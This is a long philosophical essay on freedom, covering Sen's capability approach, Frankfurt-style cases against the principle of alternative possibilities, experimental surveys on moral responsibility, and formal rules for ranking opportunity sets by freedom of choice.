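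Suppose everything in the shop except Tomas's usual chicken and wine goes mouldy. He can still carry home as many different things as before, so a measure like Carter's would show little change, but Sen would count this as a loss. Sen seems right about this, and his position is coherent, because the value of Tomas's freedom can be greater than the value of his chicken and still depend on how good the other goods are. But because it depends on those particular goods, it is not the non-specific value Carter had in mind.

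An awkward consequence of Sen's position, however, is that a change in someone's tastes can change the value of his freedom even when his options stay the same. If Tomas becomes a vegetarian, his freedom at the butcher's becomes less valuable, although he can buy what he could before. Conversely, a poor man could make his freedom more valuable by persuading himself that he loves the few things he can afford. Sen can partly avoid this because he relies on reasoned valuations and not on whatever people happen to want. The poor man may not keep his new tastes after reflection, but Tomas probably will, so his freedom would still lose value.

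### Who judges what people have reason to value?

Sen usually describes capability as the ability to do things a person "has reason to value". Sugden objected in 2006 that people do not always want what others think they have reason to want. If the public decides that nobody has good reason to value a sailing boat, a government that stops Ruth from buying one can say it has taken away nothing that matters. Sugden prefers to value opportunities for whatever people might come to want, without asking whether they have good reason to want it.

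In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen says that freedom includes being free to determine what we want and value, and he gives personal liberty a special priority over other advantages. The reasoning he has in mind is therefore at least partly the person's own, and he does not mean that officials should correct people's wishes. But he also wants public discussion to settle which functionings matter and how much weight each should have, and Sugden's objection applies here.

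A society can hardly avoid such judgements when it spends public money. It has to decide, for example, whether clinics matter more than marinas, but it can do so without forbidding anyone to buy a boat. Sugden's concern is stronger when governments use the same ranking to decide which options people may keep. Public discussion does not remove the concern, because a majority can discuss a question carefully and still be wrong about what is good for Ruth.

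Some supporters of the capability approach would limit this discussion by fixing a list of important capabilities in advance, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does. Sen finds such lists useful for particular purposes but rejects a final one. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic schooling and health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Now access to the internet matters a great deal. People can also discover through argument that they had overlooked something, as when feminists drew attention to women's freedom from fixed family roles.

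He also doesn't think people need to agree on exact weights. Someone who cares most about nutrition and someone who cares most about education can both see that slavery and severe undernourishment in children are terrible for people's freedom. Their disagreement becomes a problem only in closer cases, such as whether to spend a small budget on school meals or books.

Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, doubts that this approach is as neutral as Sen wants it to be. Sen rejects perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people want, and relies instead on a procedure of reflection that is open to any conclusion. Jansson argues that this procedure cannot avoid perfectionist assumptions. A monk, for example, may have vowed to obey his abbot and never to question the rules of his order. If Sen says the monk has reason to value this life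 only once he has examined it critically, Sen is already assuming that an examined life is better. Sen could count the monk's original decision to take the vow as enough reflection, but that would not cover someone who grew up in the monastery and never considered leaving.

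## Does freedom require alternatives at all?

Kim lost something when the thugs ordered him to stay at home, even though he wanted to stay in. Suppose they had quietly locked his front door instead, and he never tried to open it. He could not have gone out, but he stayed in for his own reasons, and many people would say he did so freely. John Locke described a similar case in 1689. Others carry a sleeping man into a room and lock the door. He wakes to find someone he has been longing to see and gladly stays, unaware that he cannot leave. Locke thought the man stayed voluntarily but was not free to go.

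Philosophers disagree about whether acting freely requires alternatives. On leeway views, people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. Sourcehood views hold that people act freely if they are the genuine origin of what they do, even if they had no alternative. Most of the debate is about moral responsibility, because the freedom at issue is the kind people need to deserve praise or blame.

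### The principle of alternative possibilities

According to the principle of alternative possibilities, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces the principle's appeal to ordinary excuses. We blame Kurt for stealing John's lunch, but we stop if we learn that a bully forced him or a disorder compelled him to do it.

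Another argument that blame requires alternatives starts from the idea that people can only have a duty to do what is possible for them. If Kristin deserves blame for robbing a bank, then she ought not to have robbed it, which means she could have refrained. This argument covers only blame. Someone who does something admirable has done what she ought to do, so the argument gives no reason to think she needed an alternative.

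The principle has to allow for earlier choices. Tom cannot control his temper when he is drunk, but we can blame him for punching someone if he chose to drink. When Martin Luther refused to recant, he supposedly said that he could do no other, but we can still praise him if his own past choices gave him such a firm conscience.

Whether the principle is true matters because of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and leaves nobody able to do otherwise, the principle implies that nobody is ever responsible for anything.

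Locke's man is a poor counterexample to the principle. Suppose he had promised to collect his daughter from school. We can blame him for deciding to stay in the room, but he could have decided to leave and then found the door locked. It is much less clear that we can blame him for being in the room all afternoon, since he could not get out. To refute the principle, we need someone who could not even have decided differently.

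### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, provides such a case. He points out that whatever makes an action unavoidable usually also makes the person do it. The bully leaves Kurt no alternative and is also the reason Kurt steals the lunch, so it is hard to tell which fact excuses Kurt.

In Frankfurt's first example, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, he is not responsible for the act. Now suppose he would have given in to the threat if necessary, but acts only on his original decision. Frankfurt thinks he is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

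Someone could reply that Jones had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who can control what Jones decides:

1. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, but he would rather not interfere unless he has to.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He can tell what Jones will decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.
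3. If Jones is about to decide against what Black wants, Black will make him decide and act as Black wishes, for example by hypnotising him or manipulating his brain.
4. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it.
5. Black therefore does nothing.

Jones could not have decided or acted differently, but he did both just as he would have without Black. Frankfurt concludes that Black's presence does not change Jones's responsibility, and that the principle is therefore false. On this view, we excuse Kurt because he acted out of fear of the bully, not because he had no alternative.

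Philosophers often discuss a version by John Martin Fischer in which Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, a computer will use the device to make him vote for the Republican. Jones votes for the Republican on his own, and the device does nothing.

### A flicker of freedom

Jones could perhaps have shown an inclination to vote for the Democrat, so he may have had a small alternative after all. Fischer calls these remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom". An inclination is not much of an alternative, because people do not usually choose their inclinations. A better alternative for defenders of the principle is that Jones could have avoided voting for the Republican *on his own*, since if he had leaned the other way, Black would have caused the vote. Perhaps voting for the Republican on his own is exactly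 what we hold Jones responsible for.

Fischer replies that this alternative is not robust enough to matter. If the device had taken over, Jones would not have chosen anything, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled by Black could make him responsible for what he did on his own. Some defenders answer that the alternative matters only as a sign that nothing determined Jones's vote. Others say that if Black had taken over, Jones would still have refrained from making the choice he actually made, and that this counts as doing otherwise.

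These answers may save the principle, but they lose part of what made it attractive. David Widerker argues that it is unreasonable to blame people unless we can say what they should have done instead. We can say that Kurt should have left the lunch alone, but "You should have let a computer take over your brain" is not that kind of answer. Fischer (2006), in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, rejects Widerker's demand altogether. He thinks we should ask whether a person met the relevant moral standards, not whether the person could have met them.

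### The dilemma about the twitch

Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet raised a more serious objection. Black relies on an early sign of what Jones will decide, such as the twitch, and that sign either guarantees the decision or does not.

Suppose the twitch guarantees Jones's decision because whatever produces the twitch also causes the decision. Then his decision was determined. Many defenders of the principle think nobody is responsible for a determined decision, so they have no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. Now suppose the twitch is only 99% reliable. Black sees it and does not intervene, but there is still a 1% chance that Jones will vote for the Democrat, so Jones has a real and robust alternative. Either way, Frankfurt does not have a clear case of someone who is responsible but could not have done otherwise.

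Fischer answers the first half of the dilemma by no longer assuming that Jones is responsible. He argues that even if Jones is not responsible, Black's presence can hardly be the reason, because Black never did anything. But if the cause of the twitch had already settled how Jones would vote, Jones had no alternative even without Black, so the fact that Black makes no difference tells us little about whether alternatives matter. In 2006, Fischer acknowledged problems with his reply to a critique by Stewart Goetz and left them for future work. He later returned to the argument, but *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* maintains that the dilemma still succeeds.

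Other philosophers have tried to answer the second half by removing the sign. *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case* (Ginet and Palmer 2010) discusses an example that Alfred Mele and David Robb designed for this purpose. Two processes run at once in a person's brain. One is his own deliberation, which nothing determines. The other will cause a certain decision at a certain moment unless he makes that decision on his own then. Suppose the second process will make Jones decide at midnight to steal a car, but at midnight he decides on his own to steal it. Nobody had to predict what he would do, but he could not have decided otherwise.

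For this to work, the backup process must also prevent Jones from reaching any other decision at midnight. Critics argue that blocking every decision but one differs little from determining that decision. Mele and Robb can reply that the blocking played no part in how Jones reached his decision, just as a locked side door plays no part in why someone leaves by the front. This seems right if his own deliberation could still have failed to produce the decision. The backup process would then have caused it, which would have been something that happened to him rather than something he did.

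Derk Pereboom's example Tax Evasion also uses a sign, but one that appears only if the person might do the right thing. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal deduction. He will not decide against it unless a strong moral reason first occurs to him. Nothing determines whether one will, and even if one does, he may still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe choose to cheat if it detects such a reason. None occurs to him, so he cheats and the device stays idle.

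Joe could not have chosen to pay, because he would first have needed the thought that triggers the device. But nothing determined that he would cheat, since the thought could have occurred to him at any moment before he decided. This seems to avoid both halves of the dilemma. The example's weak point is that Joe may have been able to make himself think about the people his taxes help, which would have been better than what he did. Pereboom might answer that Joe had no idea this would trigger a device and make the cheating no longer his own doing. But people can deserve blame for not stopping to think, even when they do not know where thinking would have led. *A Dilemma for Buffered Alternatives* (Paskell 2025) poses a further dilemma about examples of this type.

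### Control without alternatives

Even philosophers who reject the principle disagree about whether determinism would rule out responsibility. Compatibilists think people could be responsible if determinism were true, and incompatibilists think they could not. This gives four main positions:

| | Determinism would not rule out responsibility | Determinism would rule out responsibility |
|---|---|---|
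| Responsibility requires alternatives | Leeway compatibilists, such as Kadri Vihvelin | Leeway incompatibilists, such as Widerker and Ginet |
| Responsibility requires being the source, and not alternatives | Source compatibilists, such as Frankfurt and Fischer | Source incompatibilists, such as Pereboom |

Some philosophers think free will requires both alternatives and sourcehood. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya, 2024) mentions Kane as one of them.

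Fischer explains how someone can be in control without having alternatives by distinguishing two kinds of control. Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, illustrate them with an example from Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Al is having a driving lesson in a car with a second set of controls, and he turns left. If he had tried to turn right, his instructor would have taken over and turned left anyway. Al has guidance control because he steers the car to the left himself. But he lacks regulative control, which would require being able to make the car go another way. Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility.

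People have guidance control when they act from a way of making decisions that is their own and responds to reasons. If Jones heard that the Republican planned to close his children's school, his normal deliberation might lead him to prefer the Democrat. The device would stop him from acting on this preference, but his deliberation would still have responded to the reason. Fischer grants that if determinism is true, people cannot act on the reasons they in fact ignored. He requires only that the process behind their decision has the general power to respond to those reasons.

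Pereboom agrees that responsibility does not require alternatives, but he thinks determinism threatens it by preventing people from being the ultimate source of their decisions. In Frankfurt's example, Black only stands by while Jones decides. But if determinism is true, causes from before Jones was born produced his deliberation and his decision.

Pereboom's manipulation argument uses four cases in which Professor Plum kills Mrs White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly to produce his selfish reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every case he reasons about what to do, responds to reasons and acts on desires he accepts. Most people would not hold him responsible in the first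 case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth case either.

Fischer replies that Plum is responsible in all four cases but does not deserve blame in the first. He thinks responsibility makes someone a candidate for praise or blame, but whether they deserve it also depends on factors such as how they acquired their values. For example, a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse may be responsible for a wrong act without deserving blame.

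This distinction is reasonable, but it does not remove the difficulty, because Pereboom can make the same argument about blame. If Plum does not deserve blame when neuroscientists gave him his values, we still need to know why he deserves it when his genes and parents did. Fischer could say that ordinary upbringing leaves people more room to examine their values, but he would then have to explain why Plum has more room in the fourth case than in the second.

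### Does Scanlon's account need a special kind of freedom?

Scanlon considers a similar challenge. Suppose someone's intentions result from electrical stimulation of their nervous system a few minutes ago. We would not blame them for acting on those intentions. But if all our actions have outside causes, the stimulation seems to differ from those causes only in its method and timing. Scanlon calls the view that all human actions and decisions have such causes the Causal Thesis. The thesis allows some events to happen by chance, because he thinks a person whose decision depended partly on a random event in the brain would have no more control over that decision.

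He argues that blame requires a capacity to govern oneself by reflecting on reasons. What people do must depend on their reflection, the reflection must be sensitive to reasons, and their later conclusions must depend on their earlier ones. He sees no reason why earlier events could not have caused this whole process, so his account of blame does not require a freedom incompatible with the Causal Thesis. He doubts that "freedom" is the right word for this capacity.

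This explains why the sudden electrical stimulation excuses someone, since it cuts their decision off from what they had thought before. It also explains why Jones is responsible, because Black didn't interfere with Jones's reflection. Plum's case is harder for Scanlon, as it is for Fischer, because if the neuroscientists programmed Plum long ago, his thinking may be as coherent and sensitive to reasons as anyone else's.

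The kinds of value Scanlon finds in having a choice do not depend on choices being uncaused either. His restaurant order is a good guide to what he will enjoy because his tastes influence it. If nothing about him caused the order, it would be no better a guide than a dish picked at random. Similarly, an anniversary present reflects his feelings about his wife only if those feelings helped determine his choice.

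### Abilities that circumstances block

Leeway compatibilists think Jones could have done otherwise in the sense that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim, who knows how to drive but is stranded in the wilderness without a car. He still has the general ability to drive, although he cannot drive now. In the same way, Jones keeps his general ability to vote for the Democrat, because the device has not changed how he thinks.

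Some philosophers identify these abilities with dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is still fragile when someone is ready to catch it, even though it would not break if it fell. On this view, Black is ready to stop Jones from using an ability but has not taken it away. Determinism does not take abilities away either, so a person who is silent in a deterministic world has not lost the ability to speak.

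Vihvelin, among others, defends the principle in this way. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* also accepts compatibilism and rejects Frankfurt's strategy. It argues that anyone who already believes that responsibility requires alternatives should not change their mind because of stories like his.

But general abilities do not explain all our excuses. If Tim fails to drive his injured friend to hospital because there is no car, we excuse him, even though he can drive. Knowles (2025) suggests that a lack of alternatives is a good excuse partly because it lets a person say that anyone would have done the same in those circumstances. Tim can say this but Jones cannot, because plenty of people with the same device in their heads would have leaned towards the Democrat, and Black would have had to intervene. The excuse would also be useless if "those circumstances"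 included all of Jones's desires and values, since it would then mean only that anyone just like Jones would have voted as he did.

### What people who are not philosophers think

*Frankfurt and the folk* (2011), an early experimental study of these cases, found that ordinary judgements about responsibility conflict with two popular principles that require alternatives. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries. Some read about Martin, who decides on his own to kill a friend who is having an affair with Martin's wife. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain and would have used it to change his mind if he had decided against the killing. The others read about Bill, who lives in a deterministic universe and kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary.

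| | Martin, with the chip | Bill, in the deterministic universe |
|---|---|---|
| People who said he acted freely | 82% | 47% |
| Average control, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Average punishment, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Neither man could have done otherwise, but people blamed Martin more, although Bill killed three children as well as his wife. This suggests that sourcehood matters to them. But in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, people blamed and punished the two men about equally. The study also had no version in which Martin could have done otherwise, so people might have blamed him even more without the chip. Of those who read about Bill, 31% failed a comprehension question, and the figures in the table exclude them.

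Andow and Cova tested whether people simply hold everyone responsible. In their first study, 89 Americans read about Bill and about John, who kills his wife in a world where a book contains everyone's decisions before they make them. The average score for freedom and responsibility was 4.6 out of 7 for Bill and 3.3 for John. In a second study, 86 people read a version in which the book forced John to kill although he did not want to deep down, and his average score fell to 2.4. Only about 6% thought both that the book overrode John's own mind and that he was free and responsible. Andow and Cova conclude that most people care less about whether someone could have done otherwise than about whether they were the source of the action.

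The wording of the questions makes a big difference. Björnsson's *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility* reports that the share of people who hold someone responsible in a deterministic world ranges from 14% to 89% across two of the most cited studies. In one of them, it was 87% when the description mentioned thoughts and plans, and 41% when it mentioned brains and chemical reactions.

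It is also unclear how much these majorities prove. Björnsson explains that if 1,000 people each had a 50.5% chance of being right, and 605 of them agreed, that majority would be more than 99% likely to be correct. But this holds only if people make their mistakes independently. Many people confuse determinism with fate, and asking more people will not cancel out a confusion they share. The surveys are good evidence that Frankfurt's judgement about Jones is common, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

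### What Black takes from Jones

If Frankfurt is right, Jones can deserve blame without having had an alternative, but it doesn't follow that alternatives are worthless to him. Suppose Ruth books the restaurant that serves fish and liver, but the waiter will bring her fish whatever she orders. If she orders fish on Friday, she gets the dinner she chose and loses nothing that evening. But she did not know what she would want when she booked, so having this waiter reduced the restaurant's value to her from 9 to 6. People want alternatives partly in case they change their minds, and Frankfurt cases only cover occasions when they don't.

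A person can act expressively without alternatives. Fischer thinks that in acting freely we value "making a statement, rather than making a difference". He compares each free act to a sentence in the story of a person's life. Jones's vote can be such a sentence, because it comes from his own opinions. Angela Smith objects that people also want others to respond to their stories, and suggests that they care about "making a conversation". Black's presence matters more to a conversation than to a statement. If Jones's neighbours learned about the device, they could no longer tell from his vote alone what he thought, since he would have voted the same way if he had preferred the Democrat. Raz's ideal of authorship is also harder to satisfy without alternatives, since it requires a range of options.

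Alternatives can matter more for whether people may complain about a result than for whether they deserve blame. Suppose Tomas clicks "Agree" on a contract he wants, but the "Don't agree" button is broken and would also have recorded his agreement. His click still expresses his will. But on Scanlon's Value of Choice theory, the company cannot justify holding him to the contract by saying it gave him a fair chance to refuse. It would need another justification, such as that he wanted the contract and has already enjoyed its benefits.

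Jones also has a complaint against Black, even though Black never intervened. Black secretly arranged to control Jones's vote if Jones was not going to vote as Black wanted. On Shiffrin's account this is an insult to Jones, and on Darwall's it is a failure to respect his authority. If Jones found out, he could reasonably demand that Black remove the device, and "you have always voted Republican anyway" would be a poor reply.

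## Can the freedom in a set of options be measured by counting?

If Black took the device out of Jones's brain, Jones would gain an option and lose none, so he would clearly have more freedom of choice. Two sets are harder to compare when neither contains the other. Suppose Ruth can get to work by train or in a red car, and Tomas can get there in a blue car or a red car. Each has two options, but most people would probably say that Ruth has more freedom of choice. Counting options ranks them equally, yet the counting rule follows from assumptions that look harmless.

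### Three assumptions that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, made three assumptions about how much freedom of choice a set of options offers:

- All sets with a single option are equal, since none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom of choice than either of them alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, or take the same option away from both, their order does not change.

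They proved that anyone who accepts all three, and whose ranking is transitive, has to rank sets by the number of options in them. The proof builds up the sets one option at a time:

1. {train} and {blue car} are equal, because each has one option.
2. Add the red car to both. {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} are then equal too.
3. By swapping options in this way, we can show that all pairs are equal. For example, {red car} equals {bus}, so {train, red car} equals {train, bus}, which must therefore also equal {blue car, red car}.
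4. {train, red car} is better than {train}. Add the blue car to both, and {train, red car, blue car} is better than {train, blue car}. Since all pairs are equal, these three options are better than any two.
5. The same steps work for larger sets. Sets of the same size are always equal, and each extra option is an improvement.

Ruth and Tomas rank equally at step 2. Pattanaik and Xu noticed this problem and called their result the "naive principle of simply counting". They blamed the third assumption because it ignores how similar the options are. A red car adds a lot of choice for someone who could only take the train, but very little for someone who already has a blue car.

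Foster worked out what happens if we weaken the assumptions. If we assume only that a second option never makes a choice worse, rather than that it makes it better, the only new possibility is that all sets are equal, however many options they contain. If we also allow that adding the same option to two sets can turn a difference into a tie, though never reverse their order, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of five, a sixth option would add nothing, which is a crude version of the Sufficiency View. But none of these rules depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that the result depends mainly on the assumption that all single options are equal.

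In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) rejects that assumption for some cases. One way of life might include enough food and the basic liberties, while another means starvation and severe restrictions. It seems wrong to give them the same weight, even when each is the only option. Klemisch-Ahlert therefore considers giving each option a weight and adding up the weights. This approach is compatible with the other two assumptions.

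Weights do not solve the problem about Ruth and Tomas, however. If the train has a weight of 2 and each car has a weight of 1, Ruth's options add up to 3 and Tomas's to 2. But someone who could choose between two identical trains would get 4. Each weight is assigned to a single option, so the total can't reflect how similar the options are to each other. People may also disagree about the weights, and Klemisch-Ahlert proves that all possible weightings rank two sets the same way only when one contains the other.

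### Counting different kinds of options

Other rules are meant to measure how varied the options are. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu suggested sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. To use this rule, we only need to know whether the options in each pair are similar. By this rule, Ruth has two kinds of transport and Tomas has one. But similarity usually comes in degrees, which this rule ignores. If we count cycling as different from both driving and walking, the rule treats {bike, car} and {bike, foot} as equally varied.

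Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, compare how similar options are, judging for example that walking is more like cycling than like taking the train. Their rule compares sets by the two least similar options in each. In their example, walking and taking the train are the least similar of four ways to travel, so the rule treats {foot, train} as being as varied as {foot, train, bike, car}. They admit this is odd and suggest using the next least similar pair to break ties.

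Martin Weitzman's rule for measuring biological diversity requires a numerical distance between every two living things. Bervoets and Gravel think biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe give numerical weights to attributes, and count each attribute once, however many options have it. Suppose going by road and going by rail are worth 10 each, and each colour of car is worth 1. Ruth's options then score 21 and Tomas's score 12. This is the right order, but someone had to decide that going by rail is worth ten times as much as a colour of car.

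Klemisch-Ahlert proposes a rule for options we can plot on a graph, such as flats described by their size and their distance from the city centre. A new flat adds freedom only if it lies outside the range of those already available. If Ruth can rent 40 square metres one kilometre from the centre or 80 square metres five kilometres away, then a flat of 60 square metres three kilometres away adds nothing, because it is halfway between them, even though it may be the flat most people would want.

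Rules of this sort are also hard to reconcile with other plausible principles. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways to include the distances between options in a ranking that ignores preferences. Each led to an impossibility result.

Variety can also be useless. If Ruth's office is 100 miles away, being able to walk there makes her options much more varied, but she would have little reason to value it. Bervoets and Gravel therefore also consider a version of their rule that applies only to options someone could reasonably prefer to the rest.

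### What people might prefer

Foster's survey arranges the rules by how much we know about a person's preferences. If we know nothing, we can do little more than count the options, but if we know exactly what the person wants, we can judge a set by its best option alone, as in standard consumer theory.

Some economists combine the two approaches, for example by comparing the best options first and using the number of options to break ties. Foster thinks such combinations look arbitrary unless someone can explain why an option that Ruth will certainly reject is worth anything to her.

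Uncertainty about what Ruth will prefer can explain why {train, red car} offers more effective freedom than {blue car, red car}. Suppose she may turn out to prefer the train or to prefer driving, and does not care about the colour of the car. Foster says that one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might have, and more if its best option is also better under at least one. {train, red car} meets both conditions, because it is just as good if she wants to drive and better if she wants the train.

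Many sets remain unranked, such as {train} and {blue car, red car}, since each is better under one of Ruth's possible preferences. In 1995, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a useful concept of freedom must rank all sets, and proposed averaging the value of a set's best option over the possible preferences, as in Kreps's formula. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to prefer the train or driving. When she prefers the train, the train is worth 10 to her and driving is worth 4. When she prefers driving, driving is worth 10 and the train is worth 6. On average, {train} is then worth 8, {blue car, red car} 7 and {train, red car} 10.

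| Rule | {train} | {blue car, red car} | {train, red car} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Third | Joint first | Joint first |
| Number of dissimilar groups | Joint second | Joint second | First |
| Two least similar options | Third | Second | First |
| Best option, if Ruth is sure to want the train | Joint first | Third | Joint first |
| Effective freedom | Below the last set, not comparable with the cars | Below the last set, not comparable with the train | First |
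| Average value of the best option | Second | Third | First |

The six rules produce six different rankings, although {train, red car} always comes first or joint first. The rankings differ most on whether a choice between two cars is better than having to take the train. Our intuitions are also least clear here, because Ruth does not care about the choice between the cars.

When people have to decide also matters. Foster describes a film fan called Kamala, who loves dance scenes and hates fights on some nights and feels the opposite on others.

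| Film | Value on a dance night | Value on a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| A balance of both | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

If Kamala can wait until she gets to the cinema to choose, the balanced film adds nothing, because one of the others will always suit her better. But if she has to book before she knows her mood, she may want the balanced film because it is safe. Sen's stricter ranking for such cases treats one set as at least as good as another only if the first contains a single option that is at least as good as everything in the second, whatever the person turns out to prefer. This ranking rarely gives an answer. It cannot even rank {mostly dancing, mostly fighting} as equal to itself, since neither film is better in both moods.

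Foster also suggests a way to fill the gaps in effective freedom. For each set, we count all the options in the world that it makes unnecessary. An option is unnecessary if, whatever the person prefers, something in the set is at least as good. If we are certain what the person wants, this method ranks sets by their best option. If any preference is possible, no option makes another unnecessary, so the method just counts the options in the set.

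Between these extremes, Foster's count can depend on facts that Ruth has no reason to care about. Colour does not matter to her, so a red car serves her as well as a blue one, and {red car} scores 2 while {train} scores 1. If cars came in forty colours, {red car} would score 40, although Ruth's journey would be the same.

### Counting under total ignorance

Foster shows that Arrow's rule can also lead to counting if we assume that every possible order of preference is equally likely and that an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself.

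Suppose the only options in the world are the train, the red car and the blue car, with no ties in preference. There are six possible orders of preference. In each, the favourite is worth 3, the second choice 2 and the last choice 1. A single option is equally likely to come in any place, so it is worth 2 on average. With two options, the better one is worth 3 in the four orders where the set includes the favourite and 2 in the other two, so the average is (4 × 3 + 2 × 2)/6, or about 2.67. The average is the same for any two options, so Ruth and Tomas are equal again. A set with all three options is worth 3.

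We can do the same for a set of k options when there are n in the world. The k options divide the other n − k into k + 1 groups: those better than all of them, those between the best and the second best, and so on down to those worse than all of them. Since every order is equally likely, each group contains (n − k)/(k + 1) options on average. Only the options in the top group beat the best one in the set, so its average value is

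n − (n − k)/(k + 1) = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

This depends only on how many options the set has, and it rises with each one, but not in proportion to their number. If there are 99 options in the world, a set of one is worth 50, a set of two about 67 and a set of three 75. The tenth option adds less than 1. So even total ignorance does not imply that someone with ten options has anywhere near ten times as much freedom as someone with one.

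The values must also depend only on where each option comes in Ruth's order of preference. If her favourite were worth 100 when it was the train but only 10 when it was a car, having the train would matter more than having a car, even if all orders were equally likely.

Foster calls these assumptions unrealistic, and very little knowledge is enough to overturn the result. Suppose we learn only that Ruth will never rank the train between the two cars, because the cars are so similar. That leaves four orders, which we can still treat as equally likely. Each option on its own is still worth 2 on average, but {train, red car} is now worth 2.75 and {blue car, red car} only 2.5. The first two of Pattanaik and Xu's assumptions still hold in this example, and the third fails, as they suspected. We also did not need a separate measure of variety. The cars are similar in the sense that someone who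 dislikes one will probably dislike the other, so a second car is less likely than the train to help if Ruth dislikes the first.

This gives counting a better justification than it had before. An official who knew nothing about people's tastes could reasonably prefer to give them more options, even without believing that the number of options matters for its own sake. This may also help explain why most people in Ferreira and colleagues' survey ranked sets by size when asked how much freedom each set offered.

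But Pattanaik and Xu wanted to capture the intrinsic value of freedom, and this justification is instrumental. Someone who cared only about results would also count options when they knew nothing about the person choosing. So if counting seems right to us in that case, this is not much evidence that freedom is good for its own sake.

The two views differ once Ruth is certain that she will want the train. The red car then has no value as insurance, but someone who counts options because freedom is intrinsically good has to say that it still adds as much as before. That position is consistent, and counting can even avoid Gustafsson's paradox if its supporters accept that inferior options add to the value of a choice. But they need another argument for counting. Arrow preferred the explanation from uncertainty, and still mildly supported it in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006).

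### Can a ranking be neutral between values?

Liberals who do not want officials to decide which ways of life are worthwhile have a political reason to measure freedom by counting options. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett (2015) asks what a more neutral ranking would look like.

Garnett's reasons for neutrality include that the state may be wrong about what is valuable, and that everyone may benefit when people try new ways of living. At first these seem to be reasons to care about the variety of options rather than their number. Suppose a state allows only heterosexual marriage, but lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for the marriage licence. These options don't help anyone who wants a different kind of marriage. Similarly, a fridge with 500 identical cans of Coke is hardly better than one with fifty.

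However, variety also depends on values. In an example Garnett takes from Lawrence Crocker, someone who can become a poet or a baseball pitcher seems to have a more varied choice than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop, two baseball positions. But if we classified jobs by their first letter, the poet and the pitcher would belong together. We classify jobs by the kind of work because that is what interests us, and someone with unusual interests might classify them differently.

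Garnett concludes that a ranking of option sets should take into account the value of particular options, their variety and their number. Variety matters in case we have misjudged the options' value, and number matters in case we have classified them badly. How much weight each should get depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are.

This gives counting a role, but probably a small one. Garnett points out that people who disagree strongly about abortion can still agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is more varied than a choice between two packets of contraceptives. If people who disagree about values usually agree about variety, a government can rely on variety and rarely have to take sides. It would need to count options mainly for people whose interests are so unusual that nobody else can see why their options differ.

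Sugden doubts that even counting can be neutral, because how finely we divide the options before counting them depends on what we think people might want. He argues that if we value freedom partly because people may come to want things nobody has thought of, no measure can adequately capture it.

Garnett replies that we can use our reasons for valuing opportunities to decide which ones to count. This seems right, so a measure need not be arbitrary. But people who value opportunities for different reasons may count them differently, so the measure will be neutral only among those who share the reasons it is based on.

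### Measuring what is physically possible

Carter tries to avoid relying on anyone's interests by measuring physical actions. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he identifies actions by where and when they take place, and describes constraints in terms of which actions a person could physically perform together. Someone who can spend £20 on a coat or a train ticket, but not both, is less free than someone who can buy both. As Garnett explains it, the measure depends on how much physical change a person can make to the world. Like the "empowerment" that some AI researchers want to maximize, it does not depend on what the person wants.

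This seems to give the right answer about Ruth and Tomas. His two cars can take him along the same roads to the same places, while the train lets Ruth move in ways that a car does not. Carter makes a similar argument about washing powder. Having 21 brands to choose from instead of seven does not make people three times as free, because they can wash their clothes with any of them. If two brands work equally well, the second adds only the option of taking a different box off the shelf.

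Matthew Kramer found a problem with this argument. Carter's formula counts combinations of actions that a person can perform together. Washing one's clothes appears in one combination with buying the first brand and in another with buying the second, so the formula counts it twice. Carter accepted the objection and said he would like to think that the formula was at fault.

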